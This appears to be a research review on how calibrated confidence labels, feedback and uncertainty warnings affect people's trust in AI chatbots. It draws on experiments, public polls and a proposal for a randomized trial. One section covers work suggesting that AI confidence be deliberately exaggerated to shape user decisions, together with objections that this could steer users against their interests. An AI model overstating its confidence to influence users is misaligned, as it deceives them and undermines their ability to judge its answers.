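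Jones and colleagues varied the AI's accuracy, not its stated confidence, so their results bear on calibration only indirectly. But miscalibration is harder to detect than constant error. To notice it, people have to remember how often the AI was right at each level of confidence, which takes many answers. If people without feedback can't recognize an assistant that is always wrong, they are unlikely to recognize one whose confidence is ten points too high.

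Even without feedback, students could partly tell true answers from false ones. In the first four conversations, they adopted a true answer that contradicted their own 81% of the time and a false one 48% of the time. Yet students who had resisted false answers did not become more suspicious of the assistant on the last question, which suggests that they could doubt an answer without concluding that the source was unreliable. Jones and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which people learned how good an adviser was without feedback, for example from guesses that were far off. A two-option question gives fewer such clues than a numerical estimate.

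People sometimes followed an assistant even after feedback had shown them it was unreliable. In another experiment by Jones and colleagues, 123 students received feedback, and the last question was one they had felt unsure about. Those whose assistant had been wrong on all four earlier questions rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but 61% of them still adopted its final answer. People with no idea of the answer may follow an adviser they distrust, though after four errors the opposite answer would have been more likely to be right.

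Feedback also had a drawback when the assistant's record was good. In the main test, 67% of the students who knew that the assistant had been right four times gave up a correct answer that they had been almost sure of, compared with 38% of those who had the same assistant but no feedback. A good record raises trust in every later answer, including the wrong ones. A confidence score with good discrimination could warn people where the record can't, because it would tend to be lower on wrong answers.

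Jones and colleagues also found that trust in AI assistants tends to start high. In a GPT-5 experiment with feedback, the assistant persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it on the first question, before it had a track record. After four correct answers, this share rose to 90%, not a significant increase. When the assistant had been right only half the time, the share fell to 55%. If trust usually starts this high, good calibration can do little to raise it and mainly prevents its loss. The calibrated AI in the photo task showed the same pattern.

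Feedback is therefore a good explanation for the difference between the betting game and the puzzle experiment, but only a partial one for the photo task. Ten practice photographs could hardly reveal a ten-point gap, so the statement about the AI's fault probably accounted for most of the effect. An experiment could settle this by giving some people only the feedback, some only the statement, some both and some neither, at each level of confidence. It would also need far more than ten rounds with feedback to give people a fair chance of noticing the gap themselves.

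### When exaggerated confidence helps

Better calibration does not always lead to better decisions. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) argue that adjusting an AI's reported confidence to how people respond to it can produce better results than reporting it accurately. Fregosi and colleagues summarize the finding as showing that making an AI appear more confident than it is can sometimes improve users' accuracy, because people interpret probabilities imperfectly.

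For example, suppose a user's belief moves only half as far from 50% as the confidence shown on the screen. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right and the AI reports 70%, the user believes 60%. If the AI instead reports a miscalibrated 90%, the user believes 70%, so the user's belief is calibrated.

Dhuliawala and colleagues reply that Vodrahalli and colleagues did not study effects over time, so the two results do not contradict each other. In the example, a user who gets feedback would eventually notice that answers with 90% confidence are right only 70% of the time. If the user then treated 90% as 70% but still reacted half as strongly as they should, they would be back at 60%. The developer would have to exaggerate even more, and users might start ignoring the number.

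The reply is plausible, but the betting game does not test it directly. The errors in the game came in a burst and with very high confidence, unlike a steady exaggeration that developers have adjusted to people's reactions. Users who never get feedback might also never notice the exaggeration, which would make the argument about time much weaker.

Fregosi and colleagues object that exaggerating an AI's confidence is risky when the stakes are high or the task is demanding, because people are more likely to accept wrong advice given with high confidence. The photo task provides some evidence for this. Raising the AI's average confidence ten points above its accuracy reduced people's gain from 11.9 to 7.2 points, even within a single session and without feedback. But this increase was uniform, whereas Vodrahalli and colleagues fitted their changes to the way people respond. The photo task therefore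 leaves open whether a carefully fitted exaggeration would help on the same photographs.

There is also an ethical objection. Li and colleagues point out that a provider able to adjust confidence to influence users could do so for its own benefit, for example by steering them toward a decision that harms them. Users who can't check the answers couldn't tell whether the exaggeration was helping or harming them. If providers aim for calibrated confidence instead, outsiders can at least test whether they achieve it.

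### Feedback outside the laboratory

Everyday users rarely get feedback as quickly or clearly as the players in the betting game. They often ask a chatbot about things they don't know, and may learn much later, or never, whether the answer was right. Explanations are an imperfect substitute for this feedback. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave people science and maths problems that most could not solve, along with an AI's answer, which was wrong half the time. People who saw only the answer accepted 54% of the wrong ones. Those who also read an explanation in its favour accepted about 58%, and those who read arguments for and against it accepted about 47%. With 25 people in each group, these differences are too small to be reliable, but showing arguments against an answer is a promising way to raise doubt where feedback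 is missing.

Users notice some errors, but many say these errors haven't reduced their trust. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about false answers from chatbots. Of those who used chatbots, 68% had come across such answers. Asked how these experiences had affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a slight loss and 31% a considerable loss. About 11% said they deliberately adjusted their trust to what was at stake. One respondent trusted the chatbot completely when an error would do no harm, but only 70 to 80% when the answer had to be correct.

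The survey relies on self-reports from people who chose to take part after seeing it through a university, LinkedIn or email. It also can't separate the effect of false answers from the effect of the chatbot's confident tone. But it does suggest that the effect on trust depends heavily on whether users discover that an answer is false. About 14% of the users didn't know whether they had ever received a false answer, and at least two seem to have lost trust while filling in the survey, when it showed them an example.

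## Testing whether confidence labels raise trust in the general population

Most experiments described so far had between a few dozen and a few hundred participants. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested confidence labels on 5,151 people, after interviewing eight chatbot users and surveying another 1,000.

Both large samples came from the US online panel of the polling company YouGov and matched US adults in age, sex, race and education. But participants had to use an AI chatbot at least once a month, a rule that excluded 1,586 of about 3,300 respondents in the survey. The results therefore describe people who already use AI and leave out anyone who distrusts it enough to avoid it.

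The paper appeared in October 2026, but the data date from March to June 2025, so participants had experience only with older chatbots. Four of the six authors list Meta, which has its own chatbot, as an affiliation. Such a company might hope that labels raise trust, but the experiment found little sign that they do, so the affiliation is not a strong reason to doubt the results.

### What people think a confidence label means

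The eight interviewees were Americans aged 16 to 29. During hour-long interviews, they looked at mock-ups of a chatbot conversation about a medicine's side effects, with one answer marked as high confidence and another as low. All of them wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what the confidence referred to:

- the chance that the answer is right
- the share of the answer that is right
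- how closely the answer follows the source it cites
- a sign that the chatbot has already checked the answer

Several people switched between these meanings during the same interview. Calibration concerns only the chance that the answer is right. Suppose an answer contains ten facts and carries a label of 85%. Someone who reads the label as a probability will conclude that there is a 15% chance of an error somewhere, while someone who reads it as a share will conclude that one or two of the facts are wrong. A reader who thinks it measures agreement with a source learns nothing about whether the source is right, and one who takes it as proof of checking may not check at all. One participant said she wouldn't need to verify a very confident answer herself. These misunderstandings would arise even if the label were perfectly calibrated.

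Responses from eight people under 30 can show that these interpretations exist, but not how common they are. Most participants preferred percentages to words such as "high confidence", especially for health questions, though some found percentages vague without an explanation of where they came from.

Participants also imagined how they would react to mismatched labels. They thought a right answer with low confidence would be confusing but acceptable, while a wrong answer with high confidence would be much worse. One said he would probably stop using AI after such an error. People don't always do what they predict, so this is weaker evidence than the betting game, where confident errors made people more cautious.

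### How users check answers now

In the survey, 79% of respondents considered it important to know when a chatbot isn't confident about medical advice, and 77% said the same of legal matters, compared with 42% for role-playing and games. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the two least common ways of checking an answer. People more often searched online or looked at the sources the chatbot provided.

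They may still have been interested in confidence. Some may not know that they can ask for a rating, and others may rightly doubt that it would be accurate. They have reason to check answers, since about 81% reported receiving a false or inaccurate one in the previous 30 days. Almost 95% checked answers some of the time, but only 14 of the 1,000 always did.

### One screenshot, six displays

Each participant looked at one screenshot of a question and a chatbot's answer for at least 30 seconds. The question was about how to care for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of labetalol, a blood pressure medicine. Warren and colleagues randomly assigned each person a right or a wrong answer. The wrong answers recommended watering the plant every day, gave an acceleration of 8 metres per second squared instead of 2, or recommended starting labetalol at five times the usual dose.

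They also randomly assigned one of six displays:

| Display | What participants saw with the answer |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing |
| Label | "High" or "low" confidence, with a "Learn more" link |
| Bubble | The same information in a more prominent chat bubble |
| Percentage | 85% or 30% confidence |
| Source label | Icons of sources, without any confidence |
| Sources and wording | Source icons and a sentence expressing high or low confidence |

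Participants rated, among other things, how accurate the answer seemed and how much they would trust the chatbot's responses. They then learned whether the answer was right and rated their trust again.

Before they knew, no display produced significantly more trust than the plain answer. Plain labels and source icons produced slightly more trust than percentages (d = 0.13 and 0.16), and no other differences were significant. The effect size d is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual ratings. At 0.13, a random person from the more trusting group would give a higher rating than a random person from the other group about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

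These averages combine high and low confidence, so they show the effect of adding a display, not of what it indicated. Among the roughly 4,100 people who saw some form of confidence, the level did affect how accurate the answer seemed, but only a little:

| Answers | Perceived accuracy (1–5) |
|---|---|
| High confidence | 3.77 |
| Low confidence | 3.62 |
| Actually right | 3.77 |
| Actually wrong | 3.62 |

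The confidence label and the correctness of the answer had equally small effects on people's judgment. Even when the label showed low confidence, the average rating was closer to "mostly accurate" (4) than to "partially accurate" (3), though someone who took a 30% label at face value should have thought the answer was probably wrong.

Participants didn't have to act on the answer, so ignoring the label had no consequences for them. Some may not have noticed it. In the Dutch experiment with the emergency chatbot, many viewers later couldn't remember any information about its reliability. The topic affected trust more than the display did, with people trusting the gardening answers more than the medical ones (d = 0.25).

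Trust in percentages was low even though the interviewees preferred them. One possible reason is that "85%" draws attention to a 15% chance of error, which "high confidence" leaves vague. People may therefore trust an answer less when it includes the precise information they want.

### Trust after people learned the truth

Once participants knew whether the answer was right, trust no longer differed significantly between displays. Correctness now had a very large effect on trust (d = 1.94). If we picked one person who had seen a right answer and one who had seen a wrong answer at random, the first would trust the chatbot more about 91% of the time. Willingness to use the chatbot averaged 3.58 out of 5 after a right answer and 1.76 after a wrong one.

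It isn't surprising that the effect of the displays disappeared, because once people know whether an answer is right, they no longer need a confidence label to help them judge. So the result doesn't show that labels are useless when someone has to decide whether to check an answer.

Trust also fell more among people who had seen high confidence:

| Group | Average change in trust (five-point scale) |
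|---|---|
| Right answers | +0.45 |
| Wrong answers | −1.42 |
| High confidence | −0.57 |
| Low confidence | −0.41 |

After the chatbot's error was revealed, trust fell about 0.15 points further in the high-confidence group than in the low-confidence group, a small difference (d = 0.11). Warren and colleagues suggest that people judge a confident error harshly because the label has raised their expectations, and that cautious labels may be preferable. A simpler explanation is that the high-confidence group started with more trust and both groups ended at the same level. High confidence had raised perceived accuracy by 0.15 points before the reveal, and a similar rise in trust would account for the larger fall. If so, the high-confidence label did no lasting damage to trust.

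Trust fell more after wrong answers given with high confidence than after right answers given with low confidence. Most of that difference comes from correctness, since trust rose when people learned that an answer was right. A fairer test of the penalty for overconfidence would compare trust after high-confidence and low-confidence wrong answers among people who started with equal trust.

### What a calibrated label might have done

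The confidence labels were assigned at random and were unrelated to correctness. About half of the answers were right whatever the label, so 85% confidence was far too high and 30% was too low. A chatbot that behaved like this would have an expected calibration error of about 0.28 and an AUROC of 0.5. Random assignment is the right way to separate the effect of a label from the effect of the answer, but it meant that no participant used a calibrated system. Participants also couldn't have recognized a calibrated system, because each of them saw only one exchange.

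The average changes in trust allow a rough estimate of what accurate labels would do. If answers with 85% confidence were right 85% of the time, the average change after the reveal would be

0.85 × 0.45 − 0.15 × 1.42 = +0.17

instead of −0.57. For answers with 30% confidence that were right 30% of the time, it would be −0.86. Trust would then fall more after low-confidence answers than after high-confidence ones, the opposite of what the experiment found.

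This estimate assumes that people would react to each right or wrong answer as they did here. Regular users might react less to a single error, especially if the chatbot had warned them. The same figures imply that trust rises on average only when more than about 76% of the answers are right. If users found out about its errors, a chatbot with low accuracy would therefore lose their trust even if it was well calibrated.

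### Warnings about AI in general

Unlike the familiar warning that AI can make mistakes, a confidence label applies to a single answer. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, November 2026) compared the general warning with more detailed ones in a preregistered experiment on health questions. The 500 participants were US adults from an online research platform.

One group of 116 people saw only the standard warning at the bottom of a chat window. The other 384 first read a series of cards. Each card described a risk, gave an example of a bad answer to a health question and explained what was wrong with it. Some people read about general risks and others about risks specific to health. Some also read about how language models work, for example that they generate text from probabilities. Everyone then went through the same five health conversations, with answers generated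 by GPT-5.2.

Average trust was 3.13 out of 5 with the standard warning and 2.73 with the cards (d = −0.45). Cards about health risks lowered trust more than general ones did (d = −0.26). Explaining how the models work had no clear additional effect.

The cards didn't make people more confident about when to use a chatbot for health information. Participants rated their confidence at 3.97 out of 5 without the cards and 3.85 with them, which is not a significant difference. In written comments, many said they would verify important information but rarely said what they would verify or how. General warnings can lower trust in every answer without helping people identify the wrong ones.

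However, after reading the cards, people preferred chatbots less, relative to ordinary web search, for medical questions and for advice on living with an impairment. The cards had no significant effect for emotional companionship, where people preferred chatbots to search whether or not they had read the cards.

The effects also depended on what participants knew about AI, which Zhou and colleagues measured with two questions. With only the standard warning, people who knew least had the most trust and the most confidence in deciding when to use a chatbot. The cards lowered their trust the most, bringing it closer to that of better-informed people. Only well-informed people became more confident in their decisions. Zhou and colleagues ran at least ten comparisons of this kind, so chance could explain some of the results. The result for decision confidence (p = 0.001) would remain significant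 after correcting for the number of tests, but the result for trust (p = 0.033) would not.

It is unclear whether the lower trust was more warranted, because a trust rating of 2.73 doesn't correspond to a particular rate of correct answers, and the experiment didn't measure whether people rejected bad advice more often. The comparison group also didn't read any cards, so the difference includes the effect of spending several minutes reading about failures. The same cards would probably lower trust in a very reliable chatbot too, whereas a calibrated confidence score would at least be high for answers that are usually right.

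### Uncertainty in official statistics

Statistics offices face a similar choice. They often know roughly how far a figure may be from the truth, but worry that publishing this would reduce public trust in them. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested whether it does in four online experiments with 4,249 people in total.

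In one version, participants read that 1,484,000 people in the United Kingdom were unemployed. Some saw only this figure. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a vague statement that the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower. Participants then rated their trust in the number and in the people who produced it. Other versions covered tigers in India, global temperatures and migration.

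Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the comparison early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Their first study had 10,519 participants in 12 countries and used the share of infected people in their seventies who needed hospital care. The second had 2,309 participants in the United Kingdom and used current or predicted deaths. The table gives the change compared with an unqualified figure, in the same units as d:

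| Study | Trust in the number: range | Trust in the number: vague statement | Trust in the source: range | Trust in the source: vague statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Bles and colleagues, four experiments | −0.15 | −0.55 | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.21 |
| Kerr and colleagues, 12 countries | −0.11 | −0.19 | Not significant | −0.09 |
| Kerr and colleagues, United Kingdom | +0.07 (not significant) | −0.25 | Not significant | Not significant |

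Giving a range lowered trust in the number slightly or not at all, and didn't significantly affect trust in the source. Vague statements lowered trust more, though the drop was less than half as large in the later studies as in the earlier ones. Admitting uncertainty didn't raise trust in either of Kerr and colleagues' studies.

A small loss of trust in a figure is not necessarily bad. Van der Bles and colleagues point out that readers who had not thought of a figure as uncertain have good reason to trust it less when they learn that it is. Ideally, people would become more careful with the figure but still trust the office, and ranges came close to this.

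The pattern held outside the laboratory. In October 2019, readers of a BBC News article saw one of three versions of the unemployment rate: 3.9%, "an estimated 3.9%", or an estimated 3.9% with a range from 3.7 to 4.1%. Among the 1,531 readers who answered a short survey, those shown the range rated the figure as slightly less certain than those shown the plain number did (d = 0.19), but all three groups trusted the number and the statisticians about equally.

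Most other research also finds that the effect on trust in the source is small. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found no overall effect. Most of those studies used fictitious communicators, about whom people had no earlier opinion. The effect also seems to depend on the kind of uncertainty. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) found that admitting gaps in knowledge slightly raised credibility (d = 0.09), whereas reporting disagreement among experts lowered it (d = −0.12). Some of the low-confidence wording in the chatbot experiment mentioned disagreement between sources, which may be a poor way for a chatbot to express doubt.

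An average effect near zero can hide opposite reactions. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, 25 to 49% of participants in earlier studies saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, but 8 to 20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

Prior beliefs may explain some of these differences. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, gave people evidence either for or against a link between COVID-19 vaccines and a form of facial paralysis. Admitting uncertainty lowered trust when the evidence fitted what people already believed and raised it when it didn't. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment, about extreme weather. Van der Bles and colleagues found no such pattern for migration, but their texts may have been less controversial. If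 the pattern applies to chatbots, hedging would reduce trust mainly in answers users already agree with.

### Do people notice how much uncertainty there is?

A calibrated confidence score is useful only if people treat 60% differently from 90%. Research on statistics gives some reason to doubt that they do. In one experiment, van der Bles and colleagues made the range around the unemployment figure half or twice as wide. People saw the figure as about equally uncertain in every case, although they trusted it slightly more with the narrower range than with the original. Most readers probably couldn't tell whether a range was wide, because they saw only one. Participants in the chatbot experiment also saw only one level of confidence.

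People do respond when they can easily recognize the level of uncertainty. In *The Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Trust in Thematic Maps* (2026), using fuzzier map symbols to show high uncertainty significantly reduced trust, while showing low uncertainty may not have reduced it. *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* describes experiments with labels for the quality of scientific evidence, which resemble confidence labels more closely than fuzzy symbols do. A "high quality" label had about the same effect as no label, but a "low quality" label reduced trust and made people use the information less.

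If chatbot users react the same way, they already assume an unlabelled answer is reliable. Accurate labels would then lower trust in doubtful answers without raising it in good ones, so average trust would fall even though users were better informed.

### When a confident statement turns out to be wrong

Most of the experiments on statistics measured trust once, right after people read the figure. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022) also measured it after a correction, so its trial is the closest parallel to the reveal in the chatbot experiment.

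In November 2020, 328 people in the United Kingdom imagined a government representative announcing a new COVID-19 vaccine. Half read a confident announcement that it was 60% effective. The others read that it was between 50 and 70% effective and that the data didn't allow a more precise estimate. The two groups trusted the representative equally. Both then read that, according to the best research, the vaccine's effectiveness was closer to 40%. Trust fell in both groups, but it fell further after the confident announcement (d = 0.34).

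This is better evidence of a penalty for overconfidence than the changes after the chatbot labels, because the two groups started with equal trust. A higher starting point can't explain why the confident speaker ended up less trusted.

The trial doesn't show that accuracy about uncertainty protected trust, though. The corrected figure of 40% was outside the range of 50 to 70%, so the cautious announcement was wrong as well. It also explained why the estimate was imprecise and used words such as "hopefully". People seem to have forgiven the speaker because the announcement sounded careful. A chatbot that hedged every answer might keep people's trust in the same way without being well calibrated.

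A similar effect has appeared with machines. *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* describes an artificial agent that gave people advice with or without a measure of its uncertainty. People trusted the two versions about equally at first, but after the agent made an error, they trusted the version that had expressed uncertainty significantly more.

### How far the comparison applies to chatbots

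A chatbot's low confidence signals a larger possible error than a narrow range around a statistic. If unemployment is between 3.7 and 4.1%, a headline figure of 3.9% is still roughly right. A chatbot's answer about a medicine may be completely wrong, and 30% confidence means that it probably is. Low confidence should therefore reduce trust in an answer much more than a narrow range reduces trust in a statistic. The loss of trust that earlier research found with ranges can't be used to estimate how much trust a chatbot would lose by saying that its answer is probably wrong.

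The advice to use numbers instead of words may not apply to chatbots either. Vague statements reduced trust in statistics more than numerical ranges did, but percentages were the least trusted display in the chatbot experiment. However, the vague statements that Kerr and colleagues tested gave no idea of the size of the uncertainty, while a chatbot label at least distinguishes high confidence from low.

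People can also blame the uncertainty in an unemployment figure on the difficulty of measuring unemployment rather than on the statisticians. A chatbot produces both the answer and the stated uncertainty about it, so users may blame the chatbot itself, as some did when they saw first-person hedges on medical questions.

The biggest difference is that people use chatbots more often. Someone may read one unemployment figure a month and never learn how far off it was, but may ask a chatbot dozens of questions in a week and find out that some of the answers were wrong. Chatbot users therefore have a better chance to learn how reliable a chatbot's stated confidence is, but also more occasions to lose trust in one that is overconfident.

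## Looking for an effect of calibration in public opinion

The leading models' calibration errors on Humanity's Last Exam fell considerably between early 2025 and December 2026. Over roughly the same period, Americans' confidence in AI's answers rose by 15 percentage points in one series of polls. A company could easily claim that the first change caused the second. Judging that claim requires knowing what the polls measured, what else changed between them, and how small a change they could detect.

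### Trust in AI's answers

AP-NORC, a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with the research organisation NORC, interviewed 1,036 US adults between 29 July and 10 August 2026 for *State of the Facts 2026* (2026). It asked how confident they were that information from AI chatbots or search results is "reliable and factual". Half were at least somewhat confident, compared with 35% in the summer of 2024 and 38% in October 2023. Only 9% were extremely or very confident. The margin of error is 4.1 percentage points for one poll and about 6 points for the change between two such polls, so the 15-point rise since 2024 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

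Quinnipiac University (2026) found no rise in trust. The share of US adults who said they can trust information generated by AI "almost all" or "most" of the time was 22% in April 2025 and 21% in March 2026. Both this result and AP-NORC's may be right, because AP-NORC's series starts earlier and ends later, and "somewhat confident" is an easier answer to choose than "most of the time". A person who used to reject AI's answers and now uses them with caution could move up AP-NORC's scale while still telling Quinnipiac "only some of the time".

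Wording makes a large difference even within one poll. Among the people AP-NORC interviewed in 2026, 16% thought the results of AI chat programs are always or often based on factual information, while 41% thought they rarely or never are. Only 7% had a great deal or quite a bit of trust in chatbots for information about the government, the lowest of 15 sources. The 50% and the 7% come from the same 1,036 people, so an advocate and a critic could both cite this poll.

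These answers don't show whether the trust is warranted, because pollsters don't know what each respondent asks or how often the chatbot answers correctly. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults in June and found that nearly all who use chatbots for health information consider it at least somewhat helpful. Those ratings don't show whether trust is warranted either, because a false answer can seem helpful until the user learns that it is false.

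### Companies, governments and society

Many polls on "trust in AI" measure something other than trust in its answers. For *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew report published in June, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February about their confidence in companies and in the government. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) covers trust in businesses and views on whether AI does more harm than good. The table shows these trends alongside those for trust in AI's answers.

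| What people judged | Source | Response | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | AP-NORC | At least somewhat confident that they are reliable | 35% (2024) | 50% (2026) |
| Answers | Quinnipiac University | Can trust them most or almost all of the time | 22% (2025) | 21% (2026) |
| Companies | Gottfried and colleagues | Little or no confidence that they use AI responsibly | 59% (2024) | 59% (2026) |
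| Companies | Gallup | Some or a lot of trust that they use AI responsibly | 31% (2025) | 27% (2026) |
| Government | Gottfried and colleagues | Little or no confidence that it regulates AI effectively | 62% (2024) | 67% (2026) |
| Society | AP-NORC | AI will do more to hurt | 44% (2025) | 52% (2026) |
| Society | Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) |
| Daily life | Quinnipiac University | AI will do more harm than good | 44% (2025) | 55% (2026) |

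Trust in answers rose or stayed level, while views of AI's effects became clearly more negative. People can think that chatbots have improved and still worry about their effect on jobs. Between 2023 and 2026, Gallup found a five-point fall in the share of Americans who think AI gives worse medical advice than people do. It also found that the share who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 73% to 79% in a year.

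Individuals who trust AI's answers more nevertheless tend to have a better opinion of AI in general. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) describes a survey of 1,090 US adults in November 2025. Most of those with some or a lot of trust in AI's information thought AI would make society better, compared with 5% of those with no trust. However, the trends in the table don't support the inference that raising trust in answers would improve opinions of AI in general.

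Surveys in other countries often use broader wording. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. According to Jersey Finance's *Global Study*, 46% were willing to trust AI systems and 43% thought current regulation was adequate. "AI systems" can mean anything from a chatbot to software that screens job applicants, and calibrated answers would affect only some of these. Other pollsters ask about brands. The main measure in *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026) is whether people trust an AI brand to "do the right thing", which may depend on the company's privacy record as much as on its model.

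### The reasons people give for distrust

Distrust of chatbots' accuracy is a common reason for not using them, but not the most common one. Gottfried and colleagues asked the 2,502 respondents who don't use chatbots about five possible reasons. Lack of interest was a major reason for 60% and concern about personal information for 54%. "I don't trust them to give accurate information" was a major reason for 45% and a minor one for another 30%. Non-users make up 51% of US adults, so distrust of accuracy is a major reason for roughly 23% of all adults to avoid chatbots. Pew did not ask this question of users, who have more chances to see errors.

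The order is similar in the European Union. In a survey described in the European Commission's *Children’s protection online is high priority for 92% of Europeans* (2026), 39% named privacy or data protection as a barrier to using AI, 36% accuracy or incorrect information, and 32% ethical issues or misuse. The fieldwork took place in February and March 2026, according to the British news site HTN's *European survey reveals 40 percent using generative AI tools at least weekly*. The Brussels Times' *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools* reports that 80% of Europeans surveyed wanted careful regulation of AI development even if it constrains developers, while 15% wanted as few restrictions as possible.

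Pew's list of reasons did not include confident errors, and the European category covers all incorrect information. A respondent who picks inaccuracy may mean that chatbots are often wrong, or that they sound certain when they are wrong. Better calibration would address only the second complaint. Pollsters could separate the two by telling half of the sample about a chatbot that is wrong one time in five, and telling the other half that the same chatbot also warns users when it is unsure. The difference in trust would show how much people value the warning, but not how they would react to it in use.

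Many people may not notice an improvement in calibration. In an AP-NORC poll, 42% of respondents said it is difficult to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate, and 20% said it is easy. The experiments on feedback showed that people who never learn the right answers can hardly tell a reliable assistant from an unreliable one.

### Full Fact's benchmark

Independent testers can check answers that most users can't. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began developing a benchmark because no independent body was systematically evaluating chatbots in the public interest. It published the first results in October 2026 as *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Over ten weeks, its staff asked leading models the same 22 questions every day, ranging from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They scored the answers by hand for factuality,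 transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

The models answered many questions reliably, and none repeated the central false claims behind some of the more sensitive questions. But they sometimes presented outdated figures as current, or gave rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. A few answers changed over time, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer.

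The benchmark's closest measure to calibration is its transparency criterion, which includes whether a chatbot communicates uncertainty. A model can express uncertainty often and still be badly calibrated, for instance if it hedges its right answers as much as its wrong ones. Measuring calibration would require a confidence value for every answer and many more questions. Asking 22 questions daily for ten weeks produces about 1,500 answers per model, but they cover only 22 subjects. If a model gets 80% of such questions right, the 95% interval for its accuracy on similar questions extends about 17 points in either direction, which is too wide to detect a moderate gap between confidence and accuracy.

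Daily repetition can reveal problems that a single test would miss. If a chatbot gives two incompatible answers to the same question in the same week, and the facts haven't changed, at least one is wrong. If it sounded equally certain both times, its certainty didn't help users tell which. Repetition can also show when a model that was well calibrated at release has become overconfident because laws and prices have changed while its knowledge has stayed the same.

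Full Fact scored chatbots but did not measure whether the scores affected people's trust in them. If Full Fact added confidence values to its benchmark and published scores regularly, researchers would have an independent record of calibration to compare with the polls.

### Other explanations for a rise in trust

The main difficulty, even with a perfect record of calibration, is that a new model changes many things at once. Suppose a chatbot always states 95% confidence, and an update raises its accuracy from 80% to 90%. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 15 points to 5, but users also see half as many errors. If trust then rises, nobody can tell from the trend whether people responded to the smaller gap or to more accurate answers. The update may also make answers longer or friendlier, and longer explanations raise readers' confidence even when they are no more accurate.

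Growing use is another explanation. NORC asked people in April and November 2025 how often they used AI in their personal lives, and in November also how much they trusted its information:

| Personal use of AI | Share of adults, April 2025 | Share of adults, November 2025 | Some or a lot of trust, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 14% | 21% | 80% |
| Weekly | 12% | 16% | 73% |
| Occasional | 23% | 26% | 56% |
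| Never | 51% | 38% | 20% |

If each group had trusted AI as much in April as it did in November, 43% of all adults would have had some or a lot of trust in April, compared with 50% in November. Trust could therefore have risen by seven points without any change in the models.

This calculation assumes that people who start using AI come to trust it as much as existing users do. They may instead start because they already trust it, in which case growth in use would not raise the total. NORC suggests that trust and use reinforce each other, but one survey can't show which comes first. Quinnipiac University's results are a reason for caution, since the share of adults who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51% between its two polls while trust in AI's information stayed flat.

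Politics can also move opinion. Gottfried and colleagues found that the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose 20 points between 2024 and 2026, to 74%, while the share of Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. Both parties' supporters had access to the same chatbots, so changes in the models probably don't explain why their opinions moved in opposite directions. Trust in chatbots' answers is probably less partisan than trust in regulators, but news about layoffs or a serious AI accident could still affect it between two polls.

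A fall in trust would be just as hard to interpret, because correcting an overconfident model can lower trust. Trust could therefore rise or fall as calibration improves.

### A trial that could show an effect

Random assignment solves most of these problems. A provider could show randomly assigned groups of users different confidence values for the same answers from one model. Accuracy, style and the ranking of answers by confidence would be the same for every group, and news and politics would affect the groups alike.

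The experiment would need at least three versions of the model. In the earlier example of 100 answers, the overconfident model stated 76% on average and the corrected one 64%, so a difference in trust might come from the lower numbers instead of the better match. The third version should be underconfident by the same amount, with an average of 52%. Trust will be highest for the overconfident model and lowest for the underconfident one if people simply trust high numbers, but highest for the corrected model if they value calibration.

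The trial should also vary feedback. Half of the users of each version could receive a daily fact-check of one answer the chatbot gave them. Distinguishing a 12-point gap between confidence and accuracy from chance takes about 60 checked answers, or two months at that rate, so the trial would have to last longer than two months.

Researchers would need several measurements to keep trust, reliance and warranted trust apart:

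- a monthly rating of trust in the chatbot
- the question from AP-NORC's poll about AI information in general, which would show whether the effect extends beyond one product
- a record of which answers people accept, check or reject
- occasional test questions with known answers, which would show whether people reject the wrong ones more often than the right ones

Counting how many people still use each version at the end would also test the commercial objection that users leave a chatbot that expresses uncertainty.

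The number of participants depends on the size of the effect. Researchers commonly accept a 5% risk of finding an effect that doesn't exist and want an 80% chance of finding one that does, which is called 80% power. For two groups of equal size, this requires

n = 2 × 7.85 / d² people per group

Here 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.842)², where 1.96 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for 5% significance and 80% power. Warren and colleagues found a difference of d = 0.13 between plain confidence labels and percentages. Detecting an effect that small takes about 930 people per group, or 5,580 for the six groups in a trial of three versions, each with and without feedback. An effect half as large would require four times as many people.

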